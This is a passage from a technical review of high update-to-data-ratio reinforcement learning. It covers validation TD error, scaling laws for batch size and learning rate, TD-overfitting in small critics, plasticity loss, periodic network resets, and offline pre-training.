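Validation error did much better than the other measures on fish-swim but only slightly better across seven tasks. A ratio of 1 also performed best in most of these replays of recorded data, so any measure that rises with the ratio would have done fairly well. Li and colleagues treat a high validation TD error as a sign of failure but do not claim that it proves overfitting.

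AVTD uses validation TD error to choose among regularizers during training. Five agents with different combinations of layer normalization, weight decay and dropout train on one shared buffer. At each step, the agent with the lowest validation TD error acts 90% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent acts the other 10%. After every ten episodes, the method collects one more episode for the held-out set. The agents must share a buffer because TD errors grow with the size of the rewards. If each agent had its own buffer, the agent that had learned least would see the smallest rewards, have the smallest error, and be selected.

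On 13 tasks, with update-to-data ratios of 9 or 20, AVTD's average rank among seven methods was 3.15, compared with 3.60 for the best single form of regularization. On fish-swim, choosing by training error instead picked out the agent that overfitted most. AVTD failed on acrobot-swingup, where it settled on a poor choice, and it trains five agents to get one good one. Measuring held-out error is probably more useful than AVTD itself, since it requires only setting some data aside.

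### Shrinking the batch and the learning rate as the ratio rises

Validation error can expose a bad setting, but a rule that predicts a good one saves more runs. Rybkin and colleagues fitted a power law for the best batch size B* and another for the best learning rate η*:

B*(σ) = B₁ × σ^−a

η*(σ) = η₁ × σ^−b

Each task has its own B₁ and η₁, the best batch size and learning rate at an update-to-data ratio of 1, but all tasks in a collection share the exponents a and b.

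| Collection | a (batch) | b (learning rate) | Batch at σ = 8, relative to σ = 1 | Learning rate at σ = 8, relative to σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Gym, with SAC | 0.33 | 0.30 | 50% | 54% |
| DeepMind Control, with BRO | 0.47 | 0.26 | 38% | 58% |

An agent draws each transition σB times on average, so a smaller batch size B limits how often it reuses data as the update-to-data ratio σ rises. With a fixed batch, raising σ from 1 to 8 makes the agent draw each transition eight times as often. With the fitted batch, the increase is about fourfold on OpenAI Gym and threefold on DeepMind Control. To test whether batch size affects overfitting, Rybkin and colleagues compared the TD loss on random samples from the buffer with the loss on the 16 newest transitions, which come closest to the current policy's behaviour. The gap widened as σ rose and narrowed when they made the batch smaller.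 The smaller batch also reduces the computation per gradient step, so 3.6 times as many steps on OpenAI Gym take only about 1.8 times the arithmetic.

The argument for a lower learning rate is that it limits the growth of the weights. A high ratio means more updates, and a high learning rate makes each update larger. In experiments by Rybkin and colleagues, the critic's weights grew with the learning rate, and earlier work had linked large weights to plasticity loss. The relationships in both sets of measurements were noisy, and the researchers used them to motivate the laws, not to prove them.

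The table gives some of the published predictions. The learning rates fall slightly faster than the rounded exponent implies.

| Task | Batch, σ = 1 | Batch, σ = 8 | Learning rate, σ = 1 | Learning rate, σ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 448 | 224 | 0.00014 | 0.00007 |
| HalfCheetah | 416 | 208 | 0.0019 | 0.00097 |
| Finger-spin | 608 | 224 | 0.00088 | 0.00051 |
| Dog-stand | 128 | 48 | 0.00047 | 0.00027 |

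The best learning rate depends far more on the task than on the update-to-data ratio. HalfCheetah's best rate is about 14 times Ant's at any ratio, while raising the ratio from 1 to 8 only halves both. The laws can therefore adjust a setting found at one ratio for use at another, but they cannot replace tuning on the task itself.

The best batch size and the best learning rate had almost no correlation here, so an engineer can tune them separately, whereas in supervised learning a larger batch usually calls for a different learning rate. A standard formula from supervised learning estimates the largest useful batch size from the noise in the gradient. Its estimate, which compares gradients from batches of 64 and 1,024, had little relation to the best batch size here.

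Settings chosen by the laws did better on OpenAI Gym than the common practice of tuning at one ratio and keeping those settings at every other, and the advantage was larger at high ratios. The exponents are less certain. The sweep on OpenAI Gym tried only batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512, and the predicted batch size changes by just one step on that grid between ratios of 1 and 8. Rybkin and colleagues resampled their random seeds many times and averaged the best batch size from each resample, which gives values between the grid points, but a somewhat steeper or flatter law would probably have fitted about as well.

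### Why small critics need small batches

Those laws assume a fixed network size. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) varied it in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*. They trained BRO critics 256 to 4,096 units wide, mostly at update-to-data ratios from 1 to 8, with batch sizes from 16 to 4,096 depending on the task. The full grid covered four simulated humanoid tasks, with at least five seeds per setting, and they repeated part of the work with SimbaV2. To measure validation error, they ran the current policy in a second copy of the environment with a different random seed and stored those transitions in a separate buffer.

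On h1-crawl, in which a humanoid robot crawls, larger batches generally lowered the training TD error at every width. They left the validation error flat or raised it for critics 256 or 512 units wide, but wider critics could use much larger batches before their validation error stopped falling. Widening the critic also lowered both errors, the opposite of what happens when a large supervised model memorizes its training set.

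Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting. In their explanation, a small critic uses the same weights for many states, so fitting the targets in a batch also changes its estimates for other states, and the target network soon copies those changes into the next targets. A large batch makes this worse because its less noisy gradient makes the small critic follow poor targets more closely.

They tested the explanation with a passive critic, a second network trained alongside the main critic to match the same targets. The passive critic doesn't affect those targets or the agent's actions. Enlarging it should fix the problem if the cause is a network's limited ability to fit its targets. If the targets themselves are the cause, only enlarging the main critic should help much.

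The results suggested that the passive critics' validation error depended more on the main critic's targets than on their own width. When the main critic was 512 units wide, even a passive critic with 2,048 units had a high validation error, which on h1-crawl rose or fell only slowly during training. When the main critic had 2,048 units, passive critics with 512 or 1,024 units matched its targets well, and their validation error fell. Very small passive critics underfit, but this effect was milder.

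The main critic also trains the actor, so widening it changes the data the actor collects. Some of the improvement may come from that data. In addition, the passive critic's error measures how predictable the targets are, which is not quite the same as how accurate they are.

### A rule for the batch, and how closely to follow it

Fu and colleagues combined the effects of ratio and network size in one formula for the largest batch that does not yet cause TD-overfitting:

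B(σ, N) = A / (σ^a × (1 + b × N^−c))

Here N is the number of parameters, and A, a, b and c are constants fitted to each task. The batch size falls as the update-to-data ratio rises, and grows with network size before levelling off for very large networks. The next table applies the fit for h1-crawl, where A = 1,681, a = 0.30, b = 6.01 × 10⁷ and c = 1.12.

| Critic parameters | Batch at σ = 1 | Batch at σ = 8 |
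|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 135 | 72 |
| 10 million | 899 | 482 |
| 100 million | 1,577 | 845 |

On this task, increasing the network from one million to ten million parameters raises the batch size nearly sevenfold, while increasing the update-to-data ratio from 1 to 8 roughly halves it. On h1-pole, the same tenfold increase in parameters raises the batch size by only about 14%. The exponent for the update-to-data ratio varies less across the four tasks, from 0.24 to 0.49, which is consistent with the values Rybkin and colleagues found.

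The formula's prediction is off from the measured best batch size by 49% on average, only slightly better than the 55% error of a simpler formula. This error is less serious than it looks because a wide range of batch sizes works tolerably well.

| Batch used, relative to the best | Environment steps needed, relative to the best |
|---|---|
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 1.52 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 1.38 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 1.26 |
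| 1/2 to 2/3 | 1.22 |
| Best | 1.00 |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 1.16 |
| 2 to 4 times | 1.18 |
| 4 to 8 times | 1.19 |
| 8 to 16 times | 1.30 |

A batch that was too small wasted more data than one that was too large by the same factor. However, these averages combine critics of all sizes, and a large batch probably harms a small critic more than the table shows. Reusing one batch size for every network is still risky, since at a ratio of 8 the best batch size varied by a factor of about 40 across network sizes.

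More recent work casts doubt on whether a larger network always makes large batches safe. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reproduces the finding that larger TD batches stop helping past a threshold and often hurt. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) cites a result from the same year that large fixed batches degrade TD learning across network sizes. In its own tests on two long maze-navigation tasks, two TD-based agents solved at most 4.9% of attempts with a batch of 2,048 and none with 4,096, while a method that treats value learning as constrained optimization generally improved with larger batches. In a long maze, a reward passes through many bootstrapped targets, so poor targets may do more damage there than in crawling or standing tasks.

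The learning rate mattered less in Fu and colleagues' experiments than the earlier law suggests. Of the four rates they tried, from 0.0001 to 0.0006, the best was 0.0002 or 0.0003 at every network size and ratio. At their recommended settings, tuning the rate changed the data needed by at most 5% compared with the default of 0.0003. The best rate tended to fall as the ratio rose, but only weakly. Rybkin and colleagues' widest spread came from small SAC networks on OpenAI Gym, and a large normalized critic is probably less sensitive to the learning rate. Changing the target network's update speed tenfold from its best value raised the data needed by only 19%.

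### Dividing computation between the network and the ratio

A larger network and a higher ratio both save data and both use more arithmetic. Fu and colleagues extended the data law to cover the two together:

D(σ, N) = D_min + (p/σ)^α + (q/N)^β

D_min is again a lower limit, and the other constants depend on the task and the target return. Because the two terms add, using extra computation to raise the ratio can remove only the first, and using it to enlarge the network can remove only the second.

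The next table applies two of their fits. If the batch size stays the same, each row after the first requires 16 times as much computation per environment step as the starting point.

| Setting | Steps needed, h1-crawl | Steps needed, average of seven medium DeepMind Control tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Start: σ = 1, 1 million parameters | 810,000 | 1,090,000 |
| σ = 16, 1 million | 698,000 | 648,000 |
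| σ = 1, 16 million | 436,000 | 863,000 |
| σ = 4, 4 million | 472,000 | 560,000 |
| σ = 2, 8 million | 440,000 | 644,000 |

On h1-crawl, nearly all the saving comes from enlarging the network, and a mild increase in the update-to-data ratio makes no real difference. On the DeepMind Control tasks, an even split between the two is best. The fits are off by 10% on settings they include and by 18% on settings beyond them, so the difference between 436,000 and 440,000 is too small to be meaningful. All the DeepMind Control runs also used a batch size of 128, which probably understates how well the larger networks could do.

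Fu and colleagues compared their recommended settings with simpler strategies that used the same computation. Averaged over tasks, scaling only the update-to-data ratio required 1.26 times as much data as the recommended settings, and scaling only the network required 1.11 times as much. Using the recommended ratio and network with a fixed batch size required 1.03 times as much, so dividing computation well between the ratio and the network matters more than setting the batch size exactly. They advise enlarging the network and raising the ratio mildly as a starting point.

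More precise predictions than that do not seem possible. Even with more than 50 seeds per setting on h1-crawl, the best pair of update-to-data ratio and network size for a given budget was unpredictable, although the total data and computation were predictable. Many pairs perform about equally well.

### A batch of 64 on a two-armed robot

Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, trained a physical robot with a wheeled base and two arms. The robot first learned a set of reusable movements in a crude simulator, then learned tasks in the real world, such as wiping a whiteboard or sweeping rubbish into a bag, by choosing among those movements. The learner was a version of SAC with an update-to-data ratio of 10 and small networks of two layers with 256 units each.

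In one study, layer normalization and ensembles of critics were ineffective at preventing overfitting, but cutting the batch size from 256 to 64 improved performance significantly. The proposed explanation is that noisier gradients helped the agent escape poor solutions early in training.

Another possible explanation is the small amount of data. Each movement lasted 50 control steps, so a run of 30,000 control steps, or 50 minutes, produced only about 600 decisions. Training began after 60 random transitions, so even a batch of 64 was larger than the whole buffer, and a batch of 256 would have drawn each transition about four times per update at that point. Over the whole run, the average transition would have been sampled about 2,300 times with a batch of 256, against about 580 times with 64. The critics were also small, which fits Fu and colleagues' finding that small networks need small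 batches.

The finding is a reported observation, and the published comparisons test other parts of the method, so the size of the gain is unknown. It also conflicts with Smith and colleagues' result on a simulated walking robot, where layer normalization worked better than an ensemble. That robot gathered tens of thousands of transitions, and its critic trained on single control steps instead of long movements. Layer normalization limits runaway value estimates, but that may do little for an agent whose main problem is having only a few hundred examples.

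### The order in which to tune

Rybkin and colleagues' workflow is to sweep batch size and learning rate at several update-to-data ratios, then fit the two laws relating them to the ratio before comparing ratios. Fu and colleagues' results suggest choosing the network size first, because the best batch size depends on it.

1. Choose a critic with normalization, as large as the hardware can update at the ratio you expect to use.
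2. Set up held-out data. In simulation, run a second copy of the environment with another random seed. On a robot, keep about one episode in ten out of training and count it as part of the data used.
3. At a ratio of 1, try batch sizes in powers of two, with several seeds each. Extend the range until the best batch is not at either end. Judge each by the number of environment steps the agent needs to reach a target return, since a low TD error alone can mislead.
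4. Sweep the learning rate separately, around 0.0003 for a large normalized critic. For small, plain SAC networks, search from 0.0001 to 0.002.
5. Repeat both sweeps at a high ratio such as 8, and work out the exponents from the two results. If that takes too many runs, multiply the batch by 0.7 to 0.8 and the learning rate by about 0.8 for each doubling of the ratio.
6. Run a range of ratios spanning a factor of 16 with these settings, and fit the data law to choose among them.
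7. If the validation error rises with the ratio while the training error falls, halve the batch. If that does not help, enlarge the critic and return to step 3.
8. If both errors climb along with the Q-values, suspect divergence, and change the critic's normalization before tuning anything else.

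## Keeping the network able to learn from new data

Smaller batches and lower learning rates slow the harm from extra updates, but a run of a million steps at a ratio of 20 still updates the same weights 20 million times. Another remedy is to periodically reinitialize the weights and retrain them on the transitions already in the replay buffer. This often works very well, though researchers still disagree about why.

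### Two experiments on early experience

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) identified primacy bias, or lasting damage from overfitting early experience, and proposed a remedy. The damage compounds because an agent with a poor policy collects poor data. Replay adds to the risk because the oldest transitions in a growing buffer are sampled the most times overall.

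In their first experiment, a SAC agent with a simulated four-legged body collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then returned to normal training at a ratio of 1. Almost a million new transitions later, it still had not recovered. Weight decay on both the actor and the critic did not help at any of the 11 strengths they tried, from 0.00001 to 1. Hussing and colleagues later repeated this priming experiment on Finger-spin, with less lasting damage.

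The second experiment used an update-to-data ratio of 9 on the same task, and the agent did badly even though it had not been artificially primed. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialized agent with the same settings. The new agent's return rose quickly towards the best possible, so the data were good enough and the first agent had failed to learn from them.

That result shows that the fault was in the network, but not what it was. The second agent also had an easier start because it began with a large and varied buffer. It never had to make thousands of updates on a few transitions, which is when overfitting and divergence are most likely.

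### Measuring the ability to learn

When a network becomes less able to learn from new data, the problem is called plasticity loss. According to the 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later work has moved away from early overfitting as the explanation and towards measurable changes inside the network.

The most direct measure is a small test. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, take a set of inputs, record the network's outputs, and add to each output the sine of a random angle. They then train the network on these shifted targets for a fixed number of steps and compute

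plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

The average square of a sine is one half, so the loss before training is about 0.5 for any network. If training reduces it to 0.1, the plasticity is 0.8. An earlier version of the test centred all the targets on the network's average output, so the starting loss depended on how much the outputs varied.

The test measures the symptom. Researchers have proposed several causes, each with its own measure.

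- Dormant units. A unit's activity score is its average absolute activation over many inputs, divided by the average for its layer. A unit is dormant if its score falls below a chosen threshold. In a layer whose four units have average activations of 0, 0.02, 1.48 and 2.5, the layer average is 1, so a threshold of 0.1 makes two of the four dormant. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler relative, the fraction of active units, which is the share of units with an activation above zero.
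- Falling effective rank. The features that a layer computes for many inputs form a matrix, and its singular values show how much the features spread in each independent direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of singular values that add up to, say, 99% of the total. Singular values of 90, 8, 1.5 and 0.5 give an effective rank of 3, while four equal ones give 4. When the rank falls, the network has fewer distinct features with which to tell states apart.
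- Growing weights. The usual measure is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. As Palenicek and colleagues found with CrossQ, a normalized network with large weights changes direction more slowly at each update.
- Large targets. The measure is the size of the TD targets or of the largest Q-value in a batch. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite earlier evidence that training on targets far from zero causes particularly severe plasticity loss.

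Divergence can cause plasticity loss, so the two are not strictly competing explanations. Exploding Q-values produce huge targets, and fitting them can ruin the network's ability to learn later. None of the other measures is a reliable warning sign by itself, since the SAC agents described earlier kept learning with mostly dormant critics.

### Resetting the network and keeping the buffer

A reset is meant to undo all of these changes at once. For SAC, it works as follows.

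1. The agent trains normally until it reaches the reset point.
2. It replaces the weights of the actor, the critics and the target networks with new random values, and it clears Adam's running averages.
3. It keeps every transition in the replay buffer.
4. It goes straight back to acting and updating. The new actor behaves almost randomly at first, while the new critics train on everything the old agent collected.

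The replay buffer lets the agent recover after a reset. When Nikishin and colleagues emptied it at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. With the buffer intact, the new critic can use successful late episodes from its first update, which did not exist when the old critic began training. At a ratio of 32, the agent makes about 100,000 updates in a few thousand environment steps, enough to regain its earlier performance on an easy running task. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) likens this stage to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from an existing dataset.

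Nikishin and colleagues ran two controls that narrow down what a reset repairs. When they returned the weights to their exact initial values, the agent did almost as well as with new random values, so the original starting point was not the problem. Clearing only the optimizer's averages had almost no effect, and Adam rebuilds those averages within about 1,000 updates anyway.

How much of the network to reset depends on how hard its features are to learn. Resetting everything works for SAC when it learns from joint angles and velocities. For SPR, an Atari agent that also learns to predict its own future features, resetting only the last of five layers worked best, and resetting the whole network noticeably hurt performance. DrQ, which learns control from images, did slightly better with the last three of its seven layers reset than with only the last. Resetting its critic mattered more than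 resetting its actor.

The table gives SAC's interquartile mean return on ten DeepMind Control tasks, out of a possible 1,000. This is the average of the middle half of the runs, which limits the influence of a few extreme results. The agents with resets started afresh every 200,000 steps, regardless of the ratio.

| Update-to-data ratio | Updates between resets | SAC | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
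| 1 | 200,000 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 1.8 million | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 6.4 million | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 25.6 million | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 51.2 million | 39 | 520 |

Resets more than doubled the return at an update-to-data ratio of 32, but much of that gain only recovered return lost by raising the ratio. It is fairer to compare the best return with resets, 651, to the best without, 500, which is a gain of 30%. At a ratio of 1, resets seem to have lowered the return, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Dropout and weight decay, tuned over the same ratios, did worse than plain SAC.

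On Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with 100,000 environment steps each, or about two hours of play, resets raised SPR's interquartile mean score from 0.38 to 0.48, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester. The plain average rose more, from 0.58 to 0.90, but over half of that increase came from one game, *Up N Down*, where the score rose from 8,873 to 60,185. On *Pong*, resets made the agent worse.

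### Counting the interval in updates

The first row of the table shows the problem with setting the reset interval in environment steps. At a ratio of 1, an agent that resets every 200,000 steps has only 200,000 updates to rebuild its policy before the next reset. At a ratio of 256, 51 million updates degrade the network's ability to learn before each reset. Both this degradation and the recovery after a reset depend mainly on the number of updates.

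In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) scheduled resets by the number of updates. They argue that each update uses up some of a network's ability to learn and generalize, and that at a high ratio this ability runs out before the agent has collected enough data. Resetting more often at higher ratios restores it.

Sony's (2024) published code for its SAC variant, SR-SAC ("scaled by resetting"), has a default reset interval of 2.56 million updates. That is one reset every 80,000 environment steps at a ratio of 32 and every 20,000 at a ratio of 128. At a ratio of 1, a run of a million steps would end before the first reset, which fits the table, where resets did not help at that ratio.

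D'Oro and colleagues report that resets let them train with an order of magnitude more updates than usual, with significant gains on both Atari 100k and DeepMind Control. Their Atari agent, SR-SPR, reached a ratio of 16 without losing performance, eight times SPR's usual ratio of 2. Each reset moves the layers that process the image only 20% of the way towards new random values, but fully reinitialises the later layers. Nauman and colleagues used SR-SAC at a ratio of 32 as a baseline for BRO.

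In one set of control experiments, D'Oro and colleagues tested how much of this gain depends on fresh data. An online agent that makes 100 updates between environment steps is close to an offline one, so they moved some of the updates offline, onto a buffer that was no longer growing. In a thread about the paper, D'Oro (2023) reports that an agent can do some of its updates offline, but not too many, and that even a tiny amount of data collected online matters for scaling. Resets therefore let an agent get more from its data, but it still needs new data.

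### BBF and human-level play in two hours

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) presents BBF, an agent built on SR-SPR. BBF was the first agent to pass the human score of 1.0 on Atari 100k without learning a model of the game. It roughly doubled SR-SPR's score for nearly the same computation, about six hours per game on one GPU.

BBF uses an update-to-data ratio of 8 and resets every 40,000 updates, or every 5,000 environment steps, so it resets about 20 times in two hours of play. Its network has 15 layers, each four times the usual width. SR-SPR stopped improving when its network grew beyond one or two times the standard width, whereas BBF's score kept rising up to about four times.

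BBF moves its image layers 50% of the way towards random values at each reset, compared with 20% in SR-SPR. The stronger reset improved results, possibly because larger networks fit their data faster and need more regularization. Weight decay also helped, and it helped more at higher update-to-data ratios.

BBF also speeds up relearning after each reset. Its targets at first add up the rewards from ten steps before using a value estimate, and the number of steps falls to three over the next 10,000 updates. On the ten-state chain, a ten-step target would carry the final reward to the first state in a single sweep. Longer targets spread information faster but end up less accurate, so the agent uses them only soon after a reset. The discount factor rises from 0.97 to 0.997 on the same schedule.

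Resets became less necessary as critics improved. *SimBa* (2024) tested the SimBa network in SAC at update-to-data ratios of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Without resets, SimBa's performance still rose with the ratio, while BRO learned nothing useful at any of the ratios. Resetting every 500,000 updates improved SimBa further, so that at a ratio of 8 it beat BRO at 10.

### What resets cost

After each reset, the return drops sharply and then recovers. In a simulator, the recovery uses up only a few thousand steps. The drop matters more when the agent must perform well while it learns, as on a machine already in use. Ma and colleagues add that a sudden drop disturbs exploration.

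The drop in performance after a reset can be dangerous on a physical robot. Smith and colleagues' walking robot takes 20 actions a second, so 3,000 steps of recovery would mean two and a half minutes of a nearly untrained policy moving a heavy machine. The robot could instead stand still and retrain on its buffer. At a ratio of 32, those 3,000 steps correspond to 96,000 updates. These would take about 40 seconds at the 2,400 critic updates a second that Smith and colleagues reached on their computer, and somewhat longer with the actor's updates included. Nikishin and colleagues suggest this kind of offline training after each reset, or a gradual handover from the old policy to the new one, but they tested neither. D'Oro's finding about offline updates suggests that the retrained policy may still need some cautious online practice.

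Short runs may not need resets. Smith and colleagues' robot learned to walk in 20,000 environment steps at a ratio of 20. That is 400,000 updates, fewer than SimBa or SR-SAC makes between resets.

The reset interval also needs tuning. BBF resets every 40,000 updates and SR-SAC every 2.56 million. Nikishin and colleagues recommend three to ten resets over a run, but when Ma and colleagues reset an image-based agent ten times on a four-legged running task, it did so badly that they cut the number to five. Resetting late in a run is especially risky because the agent may not recover before training ends.

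### Raising the ratio once the critic has recovered

Ma and colleagues studied which part of an image-based agent, DrQ-v2, loses its plasticity. DrQ-v2 has an encoder that turns images into features, plus an actor and a critic. It trains on randomly altered copies of its images (data augmentation) and fails on many tasks without them.

One experiment tested resets with and without data augmentation. Resets helped a great deal on every task without augmentation, but with it they helped only slightly or did harm. Augmentation alone also worked better than resets alone, which suggests that augmentation already keeps the network able to learn from new data. Nikishin and colleagues had found a substantial gain from resets for the original DrQ, which also uses augmentation, but they had tuned the update-to-data ratio and the length of the multi-step targets separately for the agents with and without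 resets.

Three further tests pointed to the critic:

- Augmentation brought the critic's fraction of active units almost back to that of a new network. The encoder and actor followed similar trends with and without it.
- With a frozen encoder, already trained on a large collection of photographs, augmentation still made a large difference. Its benefit therefore could not come mainly from better image features.
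- Plasticity injection freezes a network and adds a new trainable one beside it, so the outputs do not change but the ability to learn returns. After a million steps without augmentation, injecting the critic greatly improved the agent.

Turning data augmentation off after the critic had recovered did no harm, but turning it on late did not rescue an agent that had already lost its plasticity. Ma and colleagues call this early loss irrecoverable, though the injection test shows that the agent can recover if part of its critic is new.

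Their agent did slightly better at a ratio of 1 than at 0.5 and worse at higher ratios. At 4, the critic never recovered its active units. They therefore start the agent at 0.5 and measure the critic's fraction of active units every 50,000 environment steps. When the change between two measurements drops below 0.001, the ratio rises to 2 and stays there. On the four-legged running task, the five runs switched at between 0.55 and 1.2 million steps.

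The table gives returns after two million steps, averaged over five seeds. ReDo is a method that resets only dormant units.

| Task | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 2, resets | Ratio 2, ReDo | Adaptive, 0.5 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 828 ± 59 | 793 ± 9 | 885 ± 20 | 873 ± 19 | 880 ± 45 |
| Walker Run | 710 ± 39 | 709 ± 7 | 749 ± 10 | 734 ± 16 | 758 ± 12 |
| Quadruped Run | 579 ± 120 | 417 ± 110 | 511 ± 47 | 608 ± 53 | 784 ± 53 |

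The adaptive ratio clearly performed best on the four-legged task and about as well as resets on the other two. Its average human-normalized score on 17 Atari games was 56%, compared with 42% for the best fixed ratio.

The rule checks only whether the fraction of active units has stopped changing, so a critic that collapsed early and stayed collapsed would also pass. Starting at a low ratio makes this unlikely in DrQ-v2, but a more cautious rule would also require the fraction to be high. These experiments cover only ratios from 0.5 to 2 and do not show whether a similar switch would work from 1 to 20. The idea resembles SPEQ's delayed updates.

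### Gentler alternatives

A full reset discards everything the network has learned, while a mild one may restore too little plasticity. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, replace that choice with an optimization problem. For each weight matrix W, they look for the closest matrix W̃ that treats all directions equally:

minimize ‖W − W̃‖² subject to W̃ᵀW̃ = I

The constraint makes the columns of W̃ perpendicular and of length 1, so the layer no longer stretches some input directions and flattens others. The exact solution is W(WᵀW)^(−1/2), which keeps the learned directions of W and sets all its singular values to 1.

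Suppose a layer multiplies one feature by 3 and another by 0.01. The second feature almost vanishes, so the effective rank at the 99% level is 1. FIRE sets both multipliers to 1, which restores the rank to 2 without mixing the features. Han and colleagues prove that moving the weights closer to the constraint limits how sharply the loss can curve and allows a higher effective rank and more even activity among units. The proofs assume idealized conditions, such as inputs with no preferred direction.

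Computing the exact solution is slow, so FIRE repeats a simple update that changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. This adds less than 1% to training time. Each repetition multiplies a very small singular value by only about 1.5. In the example, the weaker feature's singular value would need about 15 repetitions to get close to 1, so the number of repetitions determines how much of the lost plasticity returns.

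Han and colleagues applied FIRE once, halfway through training, to SAC on simulated humanoid tasks and DQN on Atari games. It outperformed both uninterrupted training and standard reinitialization. A single application is easier to schedule than periodic resets, but it has been tested less at high ratios. Even if the new weights stay close to the old ones, the Q-values may not, so return may drop.

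Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, change which transitions the network trains on rather than the network itself. They argue that new data has less influence as the buffer grows. If a critic has fitted nine episodes perfectly, those episodes no longer produce a gradient, and the tenth has only a tenth of the weight in the loss. After 999 episodes, a new one has a thousandth. The gradient at the start of each round of training therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of rounds, and the network takes longer to escape places where the loss is nearly flat.

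Their remedy, sample weight decay, makes recent transitions more likely to enter a batch. Each transition gets the weight

w = max(w_min, 1 − age/T)

where age is the number of steps since the agent collected it, and T and w_min are settings. The probability of drawing a transition is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For example, with T = 500,000, w_min = 0.1 and a full buffer of a million transitions, the newest transition is about 3.3 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling, and the oldest is a third as likely. This also counteracts the heavy reuse of early transitions that Nikishin and colleagues worried about.

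The method improved TD3, SAC with the SimBa network and a variant of DQN across several update-to-data ratios. The evidence that the theory explains these gains is weaker. The 1/k rule holds exactly only at the last step of an episode, where the target contains no value estimate. At earlier steps, moving targets also produce gradients, which do not necessarily shrink. Recent data also comes from policies closer to the current one, which can help for reasons unrelated to plasticity, as Fedus and colleagues' Atari results suggest.

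### Plasticity loss against divergence

The success of resets doesn't show why high ratios fail, because resets repair several kinds of damage. Nikishin and colleagues give examples of two. In one DrQ run on a standing task, Q-values diverged and stayed far too high for hundreds of thousands of steps, until a reset allowed the agent to recover. In another run, on a cart-pole task with rare rewards, the agent reached the goal in about 2% of its episodes, but its critic learned nothing from them. Resets fixed this problem too.

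Bordne and Biedenkapp looked for a sharper test by adding random noise to the agent's observations or actions. Noise that averages to zero should cancel out over a long run if the agent weights all its experience equally. An agent that relies too much on early samples has fewer samples to average over. If plasticity loss causes this reliance, methods that preserve plasticity should help more as the noise grows.

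The study trained SAC for a million steps on three DeepMind Control tasks (a two-legged walker, a four-legged runner and a walking humanoid), with five seeds per setting. It compared plain SAC with SAC plus layer normalization, resets every 200,000 steps, or both, at update-to-data ratios of 1, 4 and 8. The main comparisons use the best ratio for each method, so they do not show how the damage grew with the ratio.

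Observation noise hurt plain SAC badly on the two harder tasks, even at mild levels. As predicted, the advantage of resets grew with observation noise. Resets also had an advantage under action noise, but it did not grow with the noise. On the easy walker task, neither resets nor layer normalization improved the final return. Noise left the critic more plastic on average there, perhaps because it stopped the agent from settling too early on a simple behaviour.

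The growing advantage of resets under noise is weaker evidence for plasticity loss because Q-value divergence could also explain it. At the highest level of observation noise, all four methods did about equally badly on the humanoid task, and the walker task had shown no gain, so the advantage at that noise level probably came mostly from the four-legged runner task, where the Q-values of plain SAC diverged dramatically at a ratio of 4. Noise made divergence more likely, so we would also expect resets to help more as noise increases if divergence were the problem. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping TD learning stable matters more for SAC in noisy environments than preventing overfitting to early samples.

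The better evidence that divergence is not the only problem comes from layer normalization. It mainly prevented the values from exploding, and agents still lost some plasticity. As observation noise grew, agents with layer normalization alone fell further behind those with resets. This agrees with Li and colleagues' results on fish-swim.

Surprisingly, resets with layer normalization did worse than resets alone at all three levels of observation noise. With the combination, the critic kept losing some plasticity after every reset, whereas with resets alone the plasticity loss shrank until it was negligible. Under action noise, the combination did better than resets alone. It had also come out best in Nauman and colleagues' noise-free comparison on DeepMind Control. The noise experiments covered only three tasks, too few to overturn that result, but for a robot with noisy sensors it is still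 worth testing resets with and without layer normalization.

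## Starting from a pre-trained policy

After a reset, a network has to relearn what it lost from the replay buffer. If a useful dataset exists before online training begins, the agent can instead start from weights that already solve part of the task. Offline pre-training produces these weights by training a policy and a critic on that dataset, which might contain human demonstrations or logs from an earlier robot. Fine-tuning then continues the training online.

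An initial policy gives the agent useful data from the first episode. Without one, a long task with a single reward at the end can be nearly impossible to learn, because the agent may never find the reward. Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct choices in a row, with two options each time. Random choices open it about once in a million attempts. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao et al., 2022) uses a lock of this kind to show that the number of samples needed by simple random exploration can grow exponentially with the length of the task. It also proves that an existing policy that reaches the right states, even if it often picks poor actions there, can reduce this to polynomial growth.

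The same difference appears on AntMaze, a set of simulated tasks in which a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches the goal of a maze. In *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023), SAC scored 0 out of 100 on all four mazes when it learned from scratch. The paper's pre-trained policies started between 26 and 75 and finished between 90 and 98.

Fine-tuning a pre-trained policy usually requires a pre-trained critic too, although that critic will have errors of its own. Uchendu and colleagues pre-trained an actor to medium performance, paired it with a randomly initialized critic and continued training. Performance decayed because training moves the actor towards actions the critic scores highly, and a random critic's scores are noise.

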